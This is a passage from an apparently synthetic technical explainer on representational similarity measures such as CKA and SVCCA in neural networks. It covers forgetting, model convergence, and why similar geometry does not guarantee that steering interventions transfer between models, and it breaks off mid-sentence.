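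Layers outside the square resembled their counterparts in other training runs, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar because each run had its own dominant images. A low CKA between two large networks may therefore reflect a difference in the background colours of their dominant images. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first principal component accounted for more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. The penalty eliminated the square without reducing accuracy and made separate runs more alike.

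### Which layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare each layer during training with the same layer at the end of training. They found that layers near the input reached their final form first, and proposed freezing layers in that order to save computation. Morcos and colleagues found the same order in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward.

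Some of this order is unavoidable because a layer's activations depend on the layers before it, so a later layer will usually keep changing until the earlier ones have settled. A layer that has settled by this measure, with an SVCCA score of 1, can still rotate and stretch its activations, because SVCCA ignores invertible linear changes to the directions it keeps.

Researchers agree less about what the original SVCCA results show for separately trained networks. In their 2025 survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with finding strong similarity across random starts, while Kornblith and colleagues cite it as suggesting little similarity between intermediate layers. SVCCA did badly at matching layers across image networks, so its comparisons within one network are safer to rely on.

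### Generalising and memorising

A large enough network can fit images whose labels have been shuffled at random, but only by memorising them. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with shuffled labels, using the same shuffle each time. All ten fitted their training data almost perfectly. The researchers measured PWCCA distances between pairs of networks, layer by layer.

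In early layers, every pair of networks was about equally similar. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks had all learned the same wrong answers, yet they were as different from one another as they were from the networks trained on true labels. At the output, the networks within each group agreed closely on the training images, but only those trained on true labels agreed on new ones.

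This supports the claim that there are more ways to memorise a dataset than to learn its regularities, but it does not show that similarity is a good measure of how well a network generalises. Morcos and colleagues suggest using it that way because they found a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and the average distance within groups of networks. However, the groups differed in width, and wider networks were both more accurate and more similar, so the correlation might be much weaker among networks of the same width.

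In a third experiment, they trained 200 networks of one design with various learning rates and grouped them into five clusters by PWCCA distance. The clusters almost perfectly matched those from an earlier study of how well the networks withstood the removal of their units. In this case, networks with similar representations also responded similarly to ablation. But the learning rate probably influenced both, and each network was tested only with its own units removed.

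### Forgetting

A network that learns a second task often gets worse at the first. To find out where this happens, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Each task had its own output layer. They computed CKA between each layer before and after the second task. (The formula in their appendix squares both norms in the denominator. This must be a misprint, since a layer compared with itself would not score 1.)

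When a network trained on one task learned a second, its early layers hardly changed, while its later ones changed a lot. Two interventions on the weights supported this reading. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task barely affected how well the network learned it. Resetting the latest layers to their weights from before the second task restored much of the lost accuracy on the first, while resetting the earliest layers helped far less. Replaying old examples and penalising changes to important weights, two standard remedies for forgetting, both kept the later layers closer to their original state.

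A fall in CKA does not mean the network has lost the information. After a network had forgotten its first task, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a new linear classifier for that task on the network's internal activations.

| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| New linear classifier, after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
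| New linear classifier, untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

Most of the information was still in the network. The new classifier could draw on every layer, and it relied more on early layers than a classifier trained before the second task did. Large changes in the later layers don't always cause forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues constructed a case in which the two tasks used orthogonal features, and the final weights changed substantially without hurting performance on the first task.

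Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made a similar comparison for the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained it on new tasks either by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's earlier abilities much better. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

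One of their plots labels these scores as CKA, but they are CKNNA scores. CKNNA is a variant that keeps only the Gram matrix entries for pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models, so its values are not comparable with ordinary CKA scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that changes in a model's outputs predicted forgetting better than changes in its representation. In a small image experiment with hundreds of training runs, they fitted a curve to predict forgetting from various quantities. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved on the new task, gave an R² of 0.96, while the size of the change in activations gave only 0.52 to 0.55. They measured that change with plain distances, which increase even under a harmless rotation, so CKA might have done better, but they did not test it as a predictor.

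### Do models converge?

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola made the best-known case for convergence in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with pictures and text as shadows of the same reality. They use "representation" to mean the table of similarities between inputs, which is also what CKA compares.

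"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are better able to find a good solution if one exists. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and there are fewer of those.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world of discrete events. Some networks learn by giving high dot products to observations that occur together and low ones to those that don't. For such a network f, under suitable conditions:

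f(a)·f(b) ≈ log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions, so both networks should learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues accept that this condition fails in practice, because some sights are hard to put into words and a sentence about an abstract idea may have no picture.

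"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. It also compared image models with language models on captioned pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher its nearest-neighbour overlap with the image models. The highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

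*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tests the argument about tasks in a more controlled way, by comparing models trained on one, two or three of seven tasks. CKA rose substantially from one task to two, even between models with no task in common, then levelled off between two and three tasks in the layers studied. Models trained on the same tasks from different seeds also became more alike. This supports the idea that extra tasks restrict the solution, but the restriction seems to take effect after only a few tasks and need not keep tightening as more are added.

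Which layers converge depends on how the models differ, so a single score for two models does not show where they are similar. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image datasets had similar early layers but different later ones. Lu and colleagues describe studies in which image models trained with labels (supervised) and without them (self-supervised) had similar middle layers but different final ones. They also describe findings that convolutional networks and vision transformers differed in early layers and became more alike in later ones.

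### The recalibrated hypothesis

The similarity scores behind convergence claims rise with model width and with the number of layers searched (see the previous section), so the apparent similarity of larger models could be partly an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison with its correction based on shuffled inputs. The apparent convergence largely disappeared for measures that depend on the overall arrangement of inputs, such as CKA, but nearest-neighbour overlap between image and language models remained well above the corrected baseline.

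The paper also found that the models' local structure matched to some extent in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. It proposes replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods but not necessarily on a common global geometry.

Even the size of the surviving result is hard to judge. Koepke and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.008 among 15 million pictures, compared with 0.135 among 1,024, but the first figure is more than 10,000 times the chance level and the second is only 14 times. The models clearly share some structure, but almost all of their closest matches differ. This is compatible with the models recognising the same broad subjects and differing on finer distinctions.

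### Similar scores without a solution

Models can also have similar representations without having learned the task. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compares small transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, on five synthetic tasks such as modular arithmetic and checking nested brackets. Each score is an average over eight random seeds. CKA between architectures remained moderate even when every model performed near chance. Since none of the models had found a solution, the similarity may have come from a crude heuristic they shared or from the inputs.

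When models did learn, CKA was still informative about their architecture. On the nested-bracket task, an index of convergence was 0.90 between the two recurrent designs and 0.55 to 0.68 between recurrent networks and transformers. But the recurrent networks also generally outperformed the transformers, so differences in performance may explain part of the gap. The paper recommends reading CKA alongside task performance, probe accuracy and the similarity between models of the same architecture trained from different seeds.

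### Different scores with a shared solution

The reverse also happens. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. The networks had four architectures and two activation functions, tanh and ReLU, which determine how a unit responds to its input. Nearly all of them learned their tasks well, but the LSTM with ReLU did not train effectively on one task, so the researchers excluded it from that task.

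In one task, the networks had to remember the settings of three switches, each +1 or −1, through a long series of inputs. SVCCA distances separated the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings. The researchers then looked for fixed points, states the network stays in when no new input arrives. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three switches, with unstable points between them that steered the state towards one of the stable points.

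Researchers compared networks by nudging each network's state away from each fixed point 100 times, recording where it ended up, and tabulating the transition probabilities. These tables were very similar across architectures. The networks moved between equivalent states in the same way, although they placed those states differently in activation space.

The pattern was the same on a second task, generating a sine wave of a requested frequency. In the third task, networks had to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another. The arrangement of fixed points did not depend strongly on architecture in this task, but it did differ by activation function. The geometry was also a misleading guide to learning, because trained and untrained ReLU networks resembled each other more than trained ReLU networks resembled trained tanh networks.

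The shared structure comes partly from the tasks, since a network that must remember eight combinations needs about eight stable states. The method also required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out those that differed, which were fewer than 10 percent on the switch task. Still, anyone who had seen only the SVCCA or CKA scores would have concluded that the architectures solved the problem in different ways.

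### What a score implies about decodable information

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams showed more exactly what the scores mean in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024). If you train a linear probe on each of two networks for the same task, you can measure how well the probes' predictions agree. CKA and CCA are averages of this agreement over many possible tasks.

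For linear CKA, the derivation is short:

1. Let z be a column of n target values, one per input. For a yes-or-no property, these could be 1 and −1.
2. Give each unit a weight equal to its dot product with the target, w = Xᵀz. If half the inputs have the property, this is proportional to the difference of means.
3. The probe's predictions are Xw = XXᵀz = Kz. For the other network, they are Lz.
4. Draw the entries of z independently, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average dot product between the two sets of predictions is then tr(KL).
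5. Divide by the typical size of each set of predictions, √(tr(KK) × tr(LL)). The result is linear CKA.

When the layers have the same width, replacing the simple weights with a least-squares fit gives mean squared CCA instead of CKA. Harvey and colleagues treat the two as extremes of one family, in which the penalty on the probe's weights is very strong for CKA and absent for CCA.

A high CKA therefore implies shared information only on average across tasks, and the average gives more weight to tasks that align with large directions. In Pair 1, both networks have a large verdict direction, and the probe's predictions for the verdict task are 100u₁ in each. Its predictions for the length task are u₂ in the first network and 0 in the second, which contains no information about length. CKA is still 0.9999, so complete failure on one task barely lowers it. In Pair 2, the predictions for verdict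 are 100u₁ in the first network and u₁ in the second, and those for length are u₂ and 100u₂. The two networks' predictions differ only in size on both tasks, yet CKA is 0.02.

Procrustes distance gives a firmer guarantee. Harvey and colleagues prove that it sets an upper limit on the average distance between the two sets of predictions. Similar predictions imply a small Procrustes distance only when the representations have a low effective dimension.

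None of these averages can replace a probe for a particular property. The random targets include every way of labelling the inputs, most of them meaningless, while a researcher usually cares about one property, such as sentiment or truthfulness. Training a probe for it in both models takes little extra work once the activations are available.

### Sorting the claims

The studies in this section can be sorted by the four claims that people use similarity scores to support.

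| Claim | Where it arises | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs have a similar arrangement | Block structure, convergence of image and language models, drift from a base model | Checks for outliers and chance similarity |
| The same information is available | Redundant depth, forgetting | Probes for the property in question |
| The networks compute in similar ways | Memorising networks, recurrent networks | Task performance, and experiments on the computation, such as deleting layers or tracing fixed points |
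| The same intervention will work | Usama and Chang expect findings about input processing to carry over between language models, where CKA is 0.875, but not findings about later reasoning, where it is 0.274 | The intervention itself, carried out in the second model |

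## Why similar geometry leaves the effect of an intervention open

The effect of an intervention depends on the readout, which similarity scores leave out. Let x be the source model's activation for some input and g_A its readout. Adding a steering vector v changes the output by

g_A(x + v) − g_A(x)

Let y be the target model's activation for the same input, g_B its readout, and M the map from source to target. The carried vector is vM, and it changes the target's output by

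g_B(y + vM) − g_B(y)

The intervention transfers if adding v to x and vM to y changes the outputs of the two readouts in corresponding ways. The readouts then act on x + v and y + vM, which may be activations that no input ever produces.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a problem of transportability, the term in causal inference for whether an effect found in one setting holds in another. To justify a claim that an effect transfers, researchers must specify how the settings differ, and two models can differ in their readouts as well as their activations.

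### Interventions in three pairs

In Pair 1, the source has activations [10u₁, u₂] and the target has [10u₁, u₃], where u₁ is the verdict, u₂ is the length and u₃ is an unrelated property. Their linear CKA is 0.9999. The least-squares map from source to target, M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). It leaves a vector along the verdict direction unchanged, but it maps (0, 1), the vector that changes the length, to (0, 0), so adding the mapped vector to the target does nothing. This failure can't be detected from the quality of the fit, because the map explains 100/101 of the target's variance.

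In Pair 2, the source representation is [10u₁, u₂] and the target is [u₁, 10u₂]. Their CKA is only 0.02, but the map M = diag(0.1, 10) converts the source into the target exactly, so y = xM. Suppose the target's readout undoes the rescaling, so that g_B(y) = g_A(yM⁻¹). Then g_B(y + vM) = g_A(x + v) for every vector v, which means that adding v to the source and vM to the target produces the same output, even if the readouts are nonlinear.

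The effect of a carried vector depends on the type of map. The best rotation for Pair 2 is the identity matrix, because XᵀY is 10 times the identity. This rotation leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, but the target responds to (1, 1) as the source would to (10, 0.1), so the carried vector is ten times too strong for the verdict and ten times too weak for length. With a least-squares map, adding a ridge penalty of 1 changes the second entry from 10 to 10/(1 + 1) = 5, which halves the effect on length and barely changes the effect on the verdict.

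For Pair 3, let z be a centred column of length 1, and let both models have activations [z, z]. The source model outputs its first coordinate and the target model outputs its second. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 1, and the outputs are identical for every input. Adding (1, 0) to the activations of both models raises the source's output by 1 and leaves the target's unchanged.

Fitting a map to the data can't resolve this, because every matrix that sends (1, 1) to (1, 1) fits perfectly. The identity matrix leaves (1, 0) unchanged, which has no effect in the target. The matrix that swaps the coordinates sends it to (0, 1), which has the full effect. The minimum-norm solution, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty shrinks, has 0.5 in every entry, so it sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and moves the target's output by 0.5. Other perfect fits can give an effect of any size,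 and more inputs won't help as long as the two coordinates remain equal.

A steering vector is guaranteed to transfer if the map is exact on the sampled inputs, the two models' outputs agree on those inputs, both readouts are linear, and the vector is a weighted sum of the source's activations. If v = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …, then vM = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + …, and the linear readouts map both vectors to the same weighted sum of outputs. A difference of class means is a weighted sum of activations, so it would transfer exactly in Pair 3. Armstrong and colleagues prove a related result, that when two models correspond linearly wherever the map has data, a tool carried across by the map errs only because of the part of it that those data don't cover.

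The three pairs show why a similarity score may not predict an intervention's effect. Low-variance directions can affect the output, readouts can differ, and interventions can produce activations unlike those in the data.

### Low-variance directions can matter

CKA gives little weight to directions in which a network's activations vary little, which is safe if those directions contain only noise. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether they do by training networks to output several properties that all counted equally. In one experiment, each input was a list of 32 binary values. The easy property was one of those values, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The trained networks output both perfectly on new inputs.

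In the last hidden layer, however, the easy property accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). When CKA is used to compare two such networks, a match along the easy direction therefore counts about a hundred times as much as a match along the hard one.

Learning order accounts for part of the gap in variance. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed it, although the easy property still dominated. A nonlinear property can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard property first and counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Properties present in 10 percent of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. The bias towards easy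 properties is not universal. In one experiment with images, shape took up more variance than colour in ResNets, although the networks learned colour faster.

Steering also worked along the small directions. Lampinen and colleagues computed a vector for each property from the difference between the network's representations when the property was present and when it was absent. Adding or subtracting enough of either vector flipped the network's answer about that property for every test input. The answer about the other property didn't change unless they pushed extremely far along the hard direction. Flipping the answer took a smaller push for the hard property than for the easy one, so a mapping error too small to change the answer about the easy property could still flip the answer about the hard one.

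CCA gives every direction equal weight, which creates the opposite problem. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that most directions in this network must be irrelevant to its behaviour, because it has only two outputs. They also warn that interventions don't remove the bias on their own. Researchers usually use regression or principal components to choose which directions to test, so they may never test the small directions that matter.

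### Readouts can differ

Two models with the same representation may use it differently. If this changes their outputs on ordinary inputs, comparing the outputs will reveal it, but in Pair 3 the difference appears only after an intervention. *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer* (2026) cites the possibility that models use similar representations differently as a reason to evaluate them by intervention.

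Geometry only weakly predicts an intervention's effect even within one model, where the readout stays the same and no map is needed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measured how steering vectors for some behaviours affected other behaviours in four models. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine similarity between two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect. When signs were ignored, the correlation was 0.04. The angle between two vectors therefore weakly predicted the direction of the effect and barely predicted its size.

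Braun and colleagues analysed two-layer linear networks with output W₂W₁x. The hidden activations H in these networks can have almost any Gram matrix, even when the training error is as low as possible. Requiring the combined weights W₂W₁ to be as small as possible does not change this. But if the network also minimises ‖H‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F², the task determines the Gram matrix completely, and the hidden activations can vary only by a rotation or reflection.

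They then looked for pressures that would favour this restricted kind of solution. Good generalisation is not enough, since a network can do as well as possible on a second dataset and still have an arbitrary hidden representation. Robustness to input noise is not enough either, because the noise adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖_F², which depends only on the product of the weights.

Noise in the weights does restrict the representation. The second layer multiplies any error in the first layer's weights, and the hidden activations multiply any error in the second layer's weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss therefore grows with ‖H‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F², the same quantity that fixes the Gram matrix.

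Suppose both networks in Pair 2 output u₁ and u₂. The source's squared activations add up to 101. Its readout weights must be 0.1 and 1, and their squares add up to 1.01, so the total is 102.01. The target has the same total. A network with activations [u₁, u₂] and readout weights of 1 computes the same outputs with a total of 2 + 2 = 4. Selection for robustness to weight noise would push both networks towards this version or a rotation of it, and CKA between them would rise from 0.02 to 1.

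The same pressure would help in Pair 3. Given activations [z, z], the smallest readout that outputs z is (0.5, 0.5). If both networks used it, adding (1, 0) would move both outputs by 0.5. More generally, Braun and colleagues' analysis implies that if two networks of the restricted kind solve the same task, their hidden layers differ only by a rotation or reflection, with the readout changed to match. Applying that rotation or reflection to any steering vector from one network gives a vector that has exactly the same effect on the other network's output.

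This is a good theoretical reason to expect similar geometry and similar responses to interventions to occur together. But the proof covers only two-layer linear networks at their minimum error, and it doesn't show which solutions training finds. Braun and colleagues also ran experiments on nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits, though not on language models. They changed the hidden representation without changing the output, for instance by adding units with outgoing weights of zero. When they added noise to the weights, most of the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, as the linear theory would suggest.

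Their simulations also cast doubt on using the quality of a linear fit as evidence of shared function. The R² between two hidden layers depended more on whether each network had a restricted representation than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

Two networks can compute the same function without having features that a probe could find. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it. A network that worked this way could perform the same computation as an ordinary network even if its activations looked unrelated to the ordinary network's. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most practical uses, so the example shows what is possible rather than what trained networks are likely to do.

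### Interventions leave the data

Every natural activation in Pair 3 has two equal coordinates, so adding (1, 0) produces an activation that does not occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce unnatural activations. For example, suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre.

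They also examined three methods in trained models: patching along a difference of means, patching a learned subspace, and replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions). In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another.

Such a departure is often harmless. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and Wv = 0, adding v changes nothing downstream. In a nonlinear network, though, an unnatural activation can switch on a unit that is otherwise silent. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which a layer with activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) feeds three units:

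- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Each unit replaces negative values with 0, and the network chooses class A if the three values sum to more than 0. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting class B's mean activation from class A's gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
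| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the output for both B inputs to A, but the first changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. A copy of the network without unit 3 has the same first-layer activations and the same outputs on those inputs, so every similarity score for that layer is perfect. But the same steering vector doesn't change the copy's output for the first B input to A. The vector is an ordinary difference of means, unlike (1, 0) in Pair 3, so a vector built from natural activations can fail to transfer when the readouts are nonlinear.

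One remedy is to move the steered activation to the nearest point between natural activations of class A. In the example, this point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of class A, and the sum falls to 0. Grant and colleagues conclude that the original effect came from leaving the natural distribution. But the network doesn't classify the new point as A. An average of natural activations can be unnatural, so this remedy is a poor test of whether the steering vector captures something the network uses.

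A departure can also have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, whose score is the value of unit 3 plus a context signal, minus 1. After steering, the first B input switches from A to C once the context signal exceeds 0.75. Without steering, none of the four inputs would produce C until the signal exceeded 1.25. A researcher who tested the vector only in contexts with a weak signal would miss the switch to C.

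The practical damage from this is harder to estimate. On a synthetic classification task, Grant and colleagues learned which subspaces to patch on one group of classes and tested them on another. Patching was less accurate on the new classes when it produced activations further from the natural distribution, and a regression of accuracy on that distance had an R² of 0.73. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a training penalty on unnatural activations reduced the distance without lowering patching accuracy, so some of the distance is avoidable. Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to identify the harmful cases, and they recommend reporting how far activations move and testing interventions in varied contexts.

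### Theorems that link representation to function

Several theorems do show that similar representations imply similar function, under stated conditions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* calls two representations Z₁ and Z₂ similar if neither adds any information about the input once the other is known:

I(input; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(input; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Here I is conditional mutual information. The two representations are functionally similar for a task if the same condition holds with the correct answer in place of the input. When the input determines the answer, a representation that adds no information about the input also adds none about the answer, so similar representations are functionally similar on every such task.

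A second version restricts the maps and readouts to a chosen family, such as linear functions. The family must be closed under composition, meaning that applying two of its functions in turn gives another member. There must be a map in each direction that reproduces the other representation exactly, and each network must always produce the same activation for the same input.

With linear maps, Pair 1 fails the requirement because u₂ cannot be recovered from the target's activations. The map's R² is 0.99, and the guarantee requires exactly 1. Pair 2 meets the requirement despite its CKA of 0.02. Pair 3 also meets it, and the theorem correctly implies that any property a probe can read from one model can also be read from the other. But the theorem is about what the best possible readout could extract from natural activations. It doesn't cover the models' own readouts at [z + 1, z], which is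 not the representation of any input.

The paper also reports 12,459 comparisons between layers of vision models using stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map. As the variance explained in both directions approached 100 percent, the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95 percent of the original accuracy approached 1. Many pairs with much lower similarity could also be stitched successfully. This is encouraging for exchanging whole representations, but it may not extend to steering, because stitching feeds the late layers activations that resemble natural ones, while steering deliberately changes them.

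Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, give a bound that also applies when the match is imperfect. Let r be the target's own mean squared error on the task, and let e be the mean squared error of the best linear map from the source's activations to the target's. Suppose that changing the target's activation by some distance never changes its output by more than c times that distance. Then the best stitched network has an error of at most

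r + c²e + 2c√(er) = (√r + c√e)²

The proof replaces the target's activations with mapped ones. This introduces an average squared error of e, which the readout can amplify by a factor of at most c². Insulla and colleagues describe this as a bound in terms of kernel alignment, but e is the unexplained variance in a regression, so a high CKA does not guarantee that e is small enough.

Pair 1 shows why the factor c matters. With four inputs, the map misses only u₃, so e = 1/4. If the target's readout multiplies its second coordinate by 10, the correct output is 10u₃ and c = 10. With r = 0, the bound allows a mean squared error of 100 × 1/4 = 25. The stitched network reaches this bound because no linear map from the source can supply any part of u₃, so its best output is 0 for every input.

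In Pairs 2 and 3, e is 0 and stitching works perfectly. But the bound doesn't determine the effect of the intervention in Pair 3, because it averages errors over natural inputs. The limit c holds everywhere, so adding a vector of length 1 can't change the target's output by more than c. Effects of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all compatible with c = 1.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, come closest to the claim that two models compute in similar ways. They define an interpretation as a high-level causal description of how a model solves a task. Its implementations are all the detailed circuits that fit the description. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if each implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other. The distance between the interpretations is at most

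d + Δ + δ₁ + δ₂ + 2ω + s₁ + s₂

Here d is the error of the best linear maps between the two models' representations, in both directions, and Δ is the largest difference between their outputs on the task. Each δ measures how poorly a model's layers and outputs predict each other linearly, and ω is the error from using representations to judge distances between circuits. The terms s₁ and s₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. A lower bound shows that the interpretations must differ if d is much larger than Δ + δ₁ + δ₂. That bound also assumes that a small change to a circuit causes only a limited change in its representation.

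For Pair 3, d and Δ are both 0. Both models fit the description "compute z and output it", so they are equivalent in this sense, although one uses the first coordinate and the other the second. The effect of the vector (1, 0) depends on which coordinate a model uses, and the description omits this. A more specific description would distinguish the two models. A broad description has many dissimilar implementations, which makes s₁ and s₂ large and the upper bound loose.

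For their practical test, Sun and Toneva create variants of each model by altering components that don't contribute to the task. They then check whether representations are more similar between variants of the same model than between variants of different models. Earlier work had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits to complete a phrase with the right person's name. The test results matched this finding, with average agreement of 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Geometry can therefore help to distinguish mechanisms, but this test requires knowing which components matter for the task, which the earlier researchers had learned by intervening.

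## Testing whether an intervention transfers

The direct test is to carry the intervention into the target model, run the model, and compare the result with what the target's own version achieves. Armstrong and colleagues did this for 110 ordered pairs of language models. With an extra check on the source, their method makes a good template:

1. Find the vector in the source and confirm that it works there. Build a vector in the same way in the target and confirm that it works too.
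2. Decide which layer of the source to pair with which layer of the target.
3. Run both models on the same prompts and fit a map from the source's activations to the target's.
4. Pass the source's vector through the map.
5. Rescale the result to a strength that suits the target, and steer with it.
6. Repeat the run with the target's own vector and with three controls of the same length: a random vector, a random vector at right angles to the target's own, and a random source vector passed through the map.
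7. Report recovery, ideally at several strengths.

Recovery is the effect of the carried vector as a share of the effect of the target's own:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

Here E is the measured outcome, such as the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and E₀ is its value with no intervention. In one run, Armstrong and colleagues steered ten target models with vectors 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. On average, the targets refused 2 percent of harmless prompts without steering, 66 percent with their own refusal vectors and 45 percent with carried ones. Recovery calculated from these averages is (45 − 2) / (66 − 2), or 67 percent. When a random source vector was passed through the map, the targets refused 3 percent of harmless prompts, a recovery of 2 percent.

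The random controls show whether any intervention of that size has the same effect. The mapped-random control also tests whether the map sends every vector towards a few sensitive directions in the target.

Testing the target model's own vector also helps avoid mistaking a poor choice of layer for a failure of transfer. In Qwen2.5-72B, the model's own refusal vector had no effect at any strength when taken from halfway through the model, but made it refuse every harmless prompt when taken from three quarters of the way through. A vector transferred from another model and tested only at the halfway point would have seemed not to transfer.

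A success rate also means little without E₀. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a 2026 study by Agarwal found that steering across architectures succeeds for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) notes that Agarwal's study summarises its results as a win rate at a chosen strength. A win rate of 70 percent would indicate a large effect if the unsteered model won 30 percent of the time, but a negligible one if it won 68 percent.

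Pinto's experiments show why testing at one strength is not enough. They compare a steering vector's effect in ordinary chat with its effect when the same model works as a tool-using agent. In all five cases that qualified for the analysis, the ratio of the two effects was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. At a single strength, we can't distinguish a vector that needs more strength to have the same effect from one whose effect stays smaller no matter how much we increase the strength. Recovery is also a ratio of effects, so it has the same problem.

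### Choosing which layers to pair

Armstrong and colleagues pair layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. CKA is an obvious alternative because it matched layers very well between copies of an image network. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with a learned pairing on 42 ordered pairs of language models.

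One method trains a small attention network together with the map between activation spaces. For each prompt, the network sets how much each source layer contributes to each target layer. The learned pairings roughly follow relative depth, but each target layer draws on several neighbouring source layers.

The pairings were tested with a probe trained on one model's activations to detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions. The probe was then applied to another model's activations, after those activations had been mapped into the first model's space. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

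| Layer pairing | Similar sizes | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from CKA | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Same relative depth | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The CKA version used a softmax to convert the scores into weights and mixed the source layers by those weights, instead of choosing the layer with the highest score. Neighbouring layers often have similar CKA scores, so the weight may have been spread across many layers. The results are therefore weak evidence against using CKA to pick a single layer. They also show that relative depth is a good default, since it needs no fitting and came close to the learned pairing.

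### Same models, different recoveries

Armstrong and colleagues used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fitted each map by ridge regression on last-token activations scaled to length 1. They carried three tools through the maps:

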